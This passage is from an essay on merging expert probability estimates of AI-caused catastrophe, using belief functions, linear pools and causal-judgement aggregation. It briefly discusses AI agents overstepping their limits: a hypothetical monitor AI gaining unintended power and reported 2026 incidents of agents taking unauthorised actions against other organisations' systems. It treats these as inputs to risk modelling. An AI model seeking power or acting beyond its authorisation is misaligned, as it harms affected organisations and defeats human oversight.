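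| Concerned triplet | Sceptical triplet | Merged belief | Merged plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998) | (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) | 0.075% | 50% |
| (0.25, 0.75, 0) | (0.001, 0.999, 0) | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| (0.25, 0, 0.75) | (0.001, 0.999, 0) | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| (0.25, 0, 0.75) | (0.001, 0, 0.999) | 25.1% | 100% |

In the second row neither group admits any ignorance, and the merged figure is lower than both of their probabilities because Dempster's rule treats each triplet as separate evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. The same assumption explains why two beliefs of 0.05% combined to give 0.075%. That assumption doesn't suit people who have read the same reports and spent two months arguing about them, and Lohn and Ha-Duong advise against the rule when experts share evidence.

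For shared evidence, Lohn suggests pooling the triplets geometrically. Belief is then about 0.07% and plausibility is 96%, nearly double what the previous rule gave. The corresponding probability is 1.8%, which is exactly the geometric pool of 25% and 0.1%, because the ignorance terms cancel out of C/(C + N). Anyone who reports only the probability would therefore get the same result by pooling the two probabilities directly, without using triplets.

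A funder who needs a probability for a decision also has to choose how to extract one. Ha-Duong describes two alternatives to Lohn's formula. Philippe Smets divides the ignorance equally between the possibilities, while Barry Cobb and Prakash Shenoy rescale the plausibilities until they add up to one. For the merged triplet from Dempster's rule, these give 25% and 33%, compared with 0.15% from Lohn's formula. Smets's method gives the sceptics a 25% probability of catastrophe even before merging, because it counts half of their ignorance towards catastrophe, which is the even split that belief functions were supposed to avoid.

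### Giving each school of thought one voice

Ha-Duong uses belief functions to answer Keith. He sorts experts into schools of thought. Within a school, he assumes that everyone is reliable but that they share evidence, so he avoids counting that evidence twice. Between schools, he assumes only that at least one is right. The number of experts in a school doesn't affect its influence.

Ha-Duong tried this on interviews that Keith and Granger Morgan had conducted with 16 American climate scientists about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. One scientist was sure that it was below 1.5°C, and formed a school of one. When Ha-Duong used the scientists' probabilities as they stood, members of the larger schools contradicted one another so much that those schools had almost no effect on the combined result. The lone scientist's view dominated, giving a belief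 of 79% in a value below 1.5°C.

Ha-Duong then converted the probabilities into a form that leaves more room for ignorance. This removed most of the contradictions, but the result was not very informative. Values below 1.5°C and values between 1.5°C and 4.5°C both had a belief of zero and a plausibility of 100%, while values above 4.5°C had a plausibility of 61%. By 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered a value below 1.5°C very unlikely. The method had preserved a minority view that later evidence counted against, which is a drawback of refusing to judge between schools.

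Combining Lohn's two triplets on the assumption that at least one group is right gives a belief of almost zero and a plausibility of 99.9%. Both groups could probably accept this result, but only because it rules out almost nothing.

### What the CSET brief concedes

Lohn acknowledges many of these problems. He calls it an important shortcoming that the available rules can produce "strange and varied outcomes", and says no rule is always best. Belief and plausibility aren't always lower and upper bounds on a probability, particularly after someone merges conflicting opinions. They may also be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice with those. He describes both approaches as attempts to quantify the unknowable. His main aim is to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk.

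He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Those questions would be useful for M as well. A sceptic who has never studied power-seeking could say that she has little evidence either way, and the modeller would not have to turn her answer into 50% or zero.

They wouldn't help a sceptic who thinks M is ill-defined. If she put all her belief on "M or not M", she would still be committed to one of the two being true, which she denies. The modeller would have to ask her about servers, bank accounts and shutdown orders instead.

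## What a merged number is for, and whether anyone must believe it

The concerned expert believes 20%, the sceptic believes 0.12%, and nobody in the example believes 10.06%. It is easy to turn this into an objection to merging the two models at all:

1. A merged probability is worth having only if the people whose opinions went into it could endorse it.
2. However the modeller treats M, neither camp would endorse the result.
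3. So no merged probability of AI catastrophe is worth having.

The second premise is true, but that has little to do with M. Two people who give different probabilities cannot both endorse the same probability, even if their models contain the same variables. None of the three epidemiologists forecasting the end of polio believed their linear pool of 50%, and few people would call that a defect.

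Someone can use the merged figure of 10.06% without thinking that a careful study of AI would arrive at it. Elkin and Pettigrew borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen that helps explain why. Friends split a restaurant bill. One works out that each person owes $43, and another, just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. It would be silly to conclude that they each owe $44, which both have ruled out. Pooling their probabilities instead makes $43 and $45 about equally likely and $44 very unlikely. Neither friend is that undecided, but it is a sensible opinion for a third person at the table.

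M does matter for the inputs. If a modeller enters 50% as the sceptic's P(M), the merged model contains an opinion that nobody held before the merge. This is a different and better complaint. The purpose of the merged number determines whether the complaint is serious and whether the first premise is true.

### Summarising what people think

In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List distinguishes three things people can mean when they say what a group thinks. An "aggregate" attitude is an observer's summary of the members' opinions, like the result of a poll. A "common" attitude is one that every member holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe everyone holds, and so on. A "corporate" attitude belongs to a group that is organised well enough to count as an agent, such as a court or a company.

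The first premise of the objection in effect requires a pooled probability to be an attitude that everyone involved shares. But people pool probabilities because they disagree, so the result won't be a shared attitude.

The 10.06% figure is fine as an aggregate attitude, which is a summary and doesn't have to be coherent. List gives the example of three people voting on two claims and on their conjunction. The first accepts both claims, the second only one and the third only the other. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority rejects the conjunction. Each voter is consistent, and none of them holds all of the majority's opinions. For the same reason, the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's six premises don't have to multiply to their median for the whole argument.

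But a summary needs opinions to summarise. List says that a group's aggregate attitude to a proposition depends only on the members' attitudes to that proposition, or at most on how they would bet on it. If the sceptic has no opinion about M, we should report that only one of the two experts answered, and that the answer was 40%. Recording the sceptic's answer as 0% or 50% would misreport the survey.

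This standard also counts against geometric pooling as a summary, because the geometric pool for D changes with the opinions about M that the modeller ascribes to the sceptic. List doubts that such rules produce aggregate attitudes at all, and suggests that they may instead produce corrected versions of them, or attitudes that a group could adopt if it were an agent.

Even an accurate summary can mislead once it reaches a headline. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, notes that saying Russia believed in 1916 that Rasputin was evil implies that most Russians thought so. Saying Russia believed in 1917 that Germany's peace terms would be milder than they were implies only that a few diplomats did. He concludes that we should stop ascribing beliefs to groups, since listeners often can't tell which meaning the speaker had in mind. "Experts put the risk at 10%" has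 the same fault. "The average of two groups' medians is 10%, and the medians are 20% and 0.12%" doesn't suggest that anyone believes the 10%.

### Speaking for a group

Suppose a government sets up an advisory board made up of the concerned expert and the sceptic, and requires it to publish one set of probabilities. The board may count as an agent, in which case its opinions are corporate attitudes. List argues that these need not match what the members think. A state can act on its intelligence services' beliefs about matters most citizens have never thought about. So the board could hold a view about M even though one member had never considered it.

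Maximum-entropy completion makes most sense here, and Pettigrew proposed it for this kind of case. If the board adopts his rule and publishes 45% for M, it isn't claiming that the sceptic thinks M is as likely as not. But an agent acts on its beliefs, so the board's figures for M, for D given M and for D have to be coherent with one another, which a poll's figures don't have to be.

None of this helps someone who averages the answers to a survey. The participants in the 2023 collaboration had no procedure for adopting a joint view and made no decisions together. They were more like the people in List's example who happen to be in Times Square at a particular moment, and who have aggregate attitudes but no corporate ones.

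A harder question is whether the board's members must have the same reasons. Both experts would agree that the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe is above one in a thousand, one entirely because of M and the other entirely because of W. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose account Pettigrew discusses, holds that a group believes something only if enough of its members believe it and their combined grounds are not seriously incoherent. On her account the board might have no belief about this risk, because in each member's model catastrophe comes only by a route that the other's model leaves out.

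Pettigrew replies by imagining a scientific community that accepts one theory over its rival. Half the scientists think the theory is simpler, its rival explains more, and simplicity matters more than explanatory power. The other half think the theory explains more, its rival is simpler, and explanatory power matters more. Their reasons contradict each other, but the theory still guides their textbooks, grants and choice of conference speakers, so it is natural to say that the community believes it.

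Lackey also asks what happens to such a belief when new evidence supports one half's reasons and undermines the other's. Pettigrew answers that one could still check how often beliefs formed in this way have turned out true. That check works for a community with a long record of choosing theories, but no board has a record of forecasting existential catastrophes. If engineers showed that no AI system could ever seek power, the concerned member would no longer share the belief, leaving only the sceptic, whose estimate is barely above the threshold. The board can hold a shared belief, but readers of its report would need to know the reasons behind it to judge how long the agreement is likely to last.

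### Forecasting accurately

Someone who only wants to be right has no reason to care whether anyone endorses the number. The diversity prediction theorem, which Pettigrew traces to Francis Galton and Scott Page, supports averaging. In the theorem, a forecast's error is its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Whatever happens, the linear pool's error is smaller than the average of the experts' errors, unless the experts all agree.

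For two experts it takes one line of algebra. If their forecasts miss the truth by a and b, the equally weighted pool misses it by (a + b)/2, and

((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − ((a − b)/2)²

The last term depends only on how far apart the experts are. In the example it is 0.0994², or about 0.0099.

| Squared error if | Concerned (20%) | Sceptical (0.12%) | Average of the two | Pool (10.06%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
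| D happens | 0.640 | 0.998 | 0.819 | 0.809 |
| D does not happen | 0.040 | 0.000001 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

In both rows, the pool beats the average but loses to the better expert. This is unavoidable on a single yes-or-no question, because the pool lies between the two forecasts and one of them is always closer to the truth. Over many questions, the pool can beat both experts. Suppose two events both happen, and one expert gave them 90% and 30% while the other gave them 30% and 90%. Each expert's squared errors add up to 0.50, but a pool that gave both events 60% has a total of only 0.32, because each expert was closer on a different event. D is one event, so averaging protects the forecaster against choosing the worse expert but can't improve on the better one.

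That protection still has some value. Suppose a forecaster thinks 20% and 0.12% are equally likely to be the best available estimate. Using the pool instead of picking one of the two experts at random halves the extra squared error the forecaster should expect.

The theorem gives much less support to the merged model's figure for M. It holds for any list of opinions, including invented ones, so it guarantees only that the pool's squared error is lower than the average of the squared errors of the concerned expert's forecast and the number the modeller made up. If the modeller enters 50% for the sceptic and M doesn't happen, the pooled 45% has a squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for the concerned expert's 40%, so leaving the sceptic out would have been more accurate. Entering zero gives a better result than leaving the sceptic out if M doesn't happen and a worse one if it does, but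 the sceptic has contributed no information in either case.

A version of the endorsement objection also applies to forecasting. Bradley (2007), in *Taking Advantage of Difference in Opinion*, points out that when experts announce their opinions, each gains new evidence by learning what the others think. If they respect one another's judgement, they should revise. Someone who pools the original opinions may therefore publish a figure that every expert would reject after revising. This is much worse than publishing a figure they disagree with now, because it wastes information the group already has.

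Bradley examines a model in which revision ends in consensus. Each person repeatedly replaces their probability with an average of everyone's, weighted by how much they respect each person's judgement. Suppose the two experts each give their own opinion a weight of 90% and the other's 10%. After one round their probabilities are 18.0% and 2.1%. If they continue, they converge on 10.06%, so both would come to endorse the linear pool.

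Real experts don't seem to behave like this, and Bradley rejects the model as an account of how they should. In the 2023 collaboration, two months of discussion raised the sceptics' median by only 0.02 percentage points. A single round of averaging would produce that change only if the median sceptic gave the other side's opinion a weight of less than 0.1%. Those participants had at least had a chance to revise their estimates. It would be better to give a sceptic who has never discussed power-seeking the same chance, by letting her hear the argument before pooling her number.

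### Merging the arrows

Choosing a policy can mean merging causal judgements as well as probabilities, and a theorem limits how well any rule can do this. Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014), in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, consider experts who each judge, for a fixed list of variables, which ones cause which. They propose four conditions for a rule that combines these judgements:

The rule works for any set of diagrams the experts might draw, as long as no diagram contains a loop, in which a variable indirectly causes itself.

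(b) The merged diagram contains no loop either.

(c) Whether the merged diagram includes an arrow depends only on which experts drew it, and the rule has no bias toward including or omitting arrows.

(d) No single expert always prevails.

With three or more variables, no rule meets all four.

Majority voting can merge loop-free diagrams into one that has a loop. If one expert draws A → B → C, another B → C → A, and a third C → A → B, then each of the arrows A → B, B → C and C → A gets two votes out of three, and together they form a loop.

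With two experts we can see why other rules fail too, assuming the rule follows them where they agree. Suppose the experts disagree about the arrow from A to B, and the rule follows expert 1, who included it. By condition (c), if both experts switch their answers, the result must switch too, so the rule also follows expert 1 when she omits the arrow and expert 2 includes it. She therefore controls that arrow. By the same reasoning, one expert or the other controls every arrow. If they split control of the three arrows in a loop, each could draw only the arrows they control. Neither diagram would contain a loop, but the merged one would. So one expert has to control all of them, which condition (d) forbids.

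Each condition suggests a way around the problem. We can give up (a) if the experts agree about the order in which things happen. Arrows then run only from earlier variables to later ones, so no loop can form, and the rule has to handle only some sets of diagrams. Giving up (b) means accepting feedback, which is sometimes realistic, as when AI systems gain power and use it to gain more. One way to give up (c) is to make arrows harder to include than to omit. For example, a rule that includes an arrow only if more than two-thirds of the experts drew it can't create a loop among three variables, because each expert can have drawn at most two of the loop's three arrows. Giving up (d) means deferring to one expert, which is reasonable if only one of them has studied the subject.

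The first escape is available for AI risk, since both experts would place M and W before D, so the theorem doesn't prevent the two models from merging. The obstacle is the earlier assumption that every expert has judged every pair of variables. A sceptic who has never considered M hasn't judged whether it has an arrow to D, and counting her silence as a "no" repeats the mistake of treating an omission as a denial. Friedenberg and Halpern's rule avoids this by also taking into account what each expert considered, which violates condition (c) in a different way.

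### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Merging may still be necessary when both camps support the same policy, because they may support it for different reasons. Economists often rely on the Pareto principle, according to which society should prefer one option to another if all its members do. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that this is much too broad. He calls unanimity "spurious" when people share a preference but not their reasons for it, and holds that an observer who must decide what would be best need not defer to it. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each expects to win. They can't both be right, so their agreement is little reason to favour the war.

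The two AI camps could agree in this way on a government plan to put one powerful AI system in charge of monitoring all the others, as well as every laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. The concerned expert supports the plan because he expects the monitor to catch other systems that seek power, which would halve P(M). The sceptic supports it because she expects the monitor to catch people, which would halve P(W) and therefore her estimate of D. She also expects the monitor to accumulate power nobody meant it to have, doubling P(M) from 40% to 80%. That doesn't bother her, because she thinks M makes no difference to the risk of catastrophe.

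| Without the monitor → with it | Concerned | Sceptical | Each variable averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(M) | 40% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 40% → 50% |
| P(D\|M) | 50% → 50% | 0.12% → 0.06% | 25.06% → 25.03% |
| P(D) | 20% → 10% | 0.12% → 0.06% | 10.06% → 12.5% |

Each expert thinks the monitor would halve the risk, so the average of their totals also halves, from 10.06% to 5.03%. But the model that averages each variable separately makes the monitor look harmful, because it includes the case where the sceptic is right about what the monitor would do and the concerned expert is right about how dangerous that would be. In that case the risk is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, twice the concerned expert's original estimate.

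This seems the best reply to the first premise of the endorsement objection, since it shows that a merged model can be useful precisely because its sources would reject it. Neither expert believes the 12.5%, and neither could have given the warning, because the danger appears only when someone combines half of one expert's view with half of the other's.

A merged number is useful only if its inputs are real. Mongin requires the observer to be "non-creative", meaning that the observer's reasons should come only from the individuals' preferences and their reasons for them. A modeller who invents the sceptic's 40% and 80% could produce a warning about any policy. These numbers have to come from the sceptic, and the government can get them only by asking her about M.

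Mongin separates the Pareto principle from the principle that political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people, so he doesn't conclude that governments should overrule unanimous citizens. If a parliament votes unanimously for the monitor but its members' reasons conflict, the vote may still make the plan legitimate, though it isn't evidence that the plan would work.

### The options side by side

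The table gives the equally weighted linear pools for the main ways of treating the sceptic's silence.

| Treatment of M | Pooled P(D) | Pooled P(M) | Pooled P(D\|M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed out of both models | 10.06% | None | None |
| Sceptic's P(M) set to zero | 10.06% | 20% | 50% |
| Maximum-entropy completion | 10.06% | 45% | 22% |
| Sceptic thinks M likely but almost harmless (40% and 0.3%) | 10.06% | 40% | 25% |
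| Models kept separate | 0.12% and 20% | None | None |

If the aim is to summarize opinions about D, it makes no difference which of the first four rows is used, and the last row is more informative than any of them. Belief functions would add a measure of ignorance, but there is no settled rule for using them to combine the camps' views.

As with the alignment grant, the choice matters little to anyone deciding whether to prevent M. In all three completed models, a policy that ruled out M and changed nothing else would cut the pooled risk to 0.06% or less.

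The rows give different risks of catastrophe once evidence about M arrives. If M happened, the last column would become the pooled risk, and it would be too late to ask the sceptic calmly what she had meant.

### The incidents of 2026

Milder evidence already exists. In 2026, AI developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions, some against other organisations' computer systems.

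These incidents are too small to count as M and fall far short of the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. It is less clear whether they were small cases of M. A concerned reader could say that the agents gained access their makers never meant them to have, and that more capable agents would gain more. A sceptic could say that companies tested hacking tools carelessly and then brought them under control, as companies do with other dangerous products. Both descriptions fit the outline of events, so the disclosures alone don't establish which is right.

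They could still be evidence about M. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone thinks such incidents are twice as likely if M will happen as if it won't, and that they provide no other evidence about D. The concerned expert's P(M) then rises from 40% to 57%, and his P(D) from 20% to 29%. The table shows the effect on four sceptics who each started with a total of 0.12%, and on a linear pool formed before the incidents and updated afterwards.

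| The sceptic thought M was | Her P(M) | Her P(D) | Updated pool for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0% → 0% | 0.12% → 0.12% | 16.7% |
| As likely as not, and irrelevant to D | 50% → 67% | 0.12% → 0.12% | 13.9% |
| Likely but almost harmless | 40% → 57% | 0.12% → 0.17% | 14.4% |
| Very rare but dangerous (0.24% and 50%) | 0.24% → 0.48% | 0.12% → 0.24% | 16.7% |

The pooled risk, which was 10.06% for all four, now depends on what the sceptic's silence meant. It rises most for the sceptics who thought M impossible or very rare, because the incidents surprised them most and so cost them the most weight in the pool. (If each expert updates first and the modeller pools afterwards, the result is between 14.3% and 14.4% in every row.)

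The incidents are therefore a good way to test how sceptics think about M. If a sceptic's total risk estimate doubles after them, she probably always thought M was dangerous but unlikely. If it doesn't change, she may have ruled M out, or she may think M is harmless or the incidents are irrelevant. We would have to ask her about M separately to know which.

The 2023 forecasts came three years too early to show whether either camp moved. Asking the same people the same questions again could show this, but the answers would need careful interpretation. Public incidents attract policymakers' attention, and attention of that kind lowered some concerned forecasts in 2023. A concerned forecaster could decide that M has become more likely but that people are now better prepared for it, and so give the same P(D) as before. An interviewer who asked only for P(D) would miss both changes.
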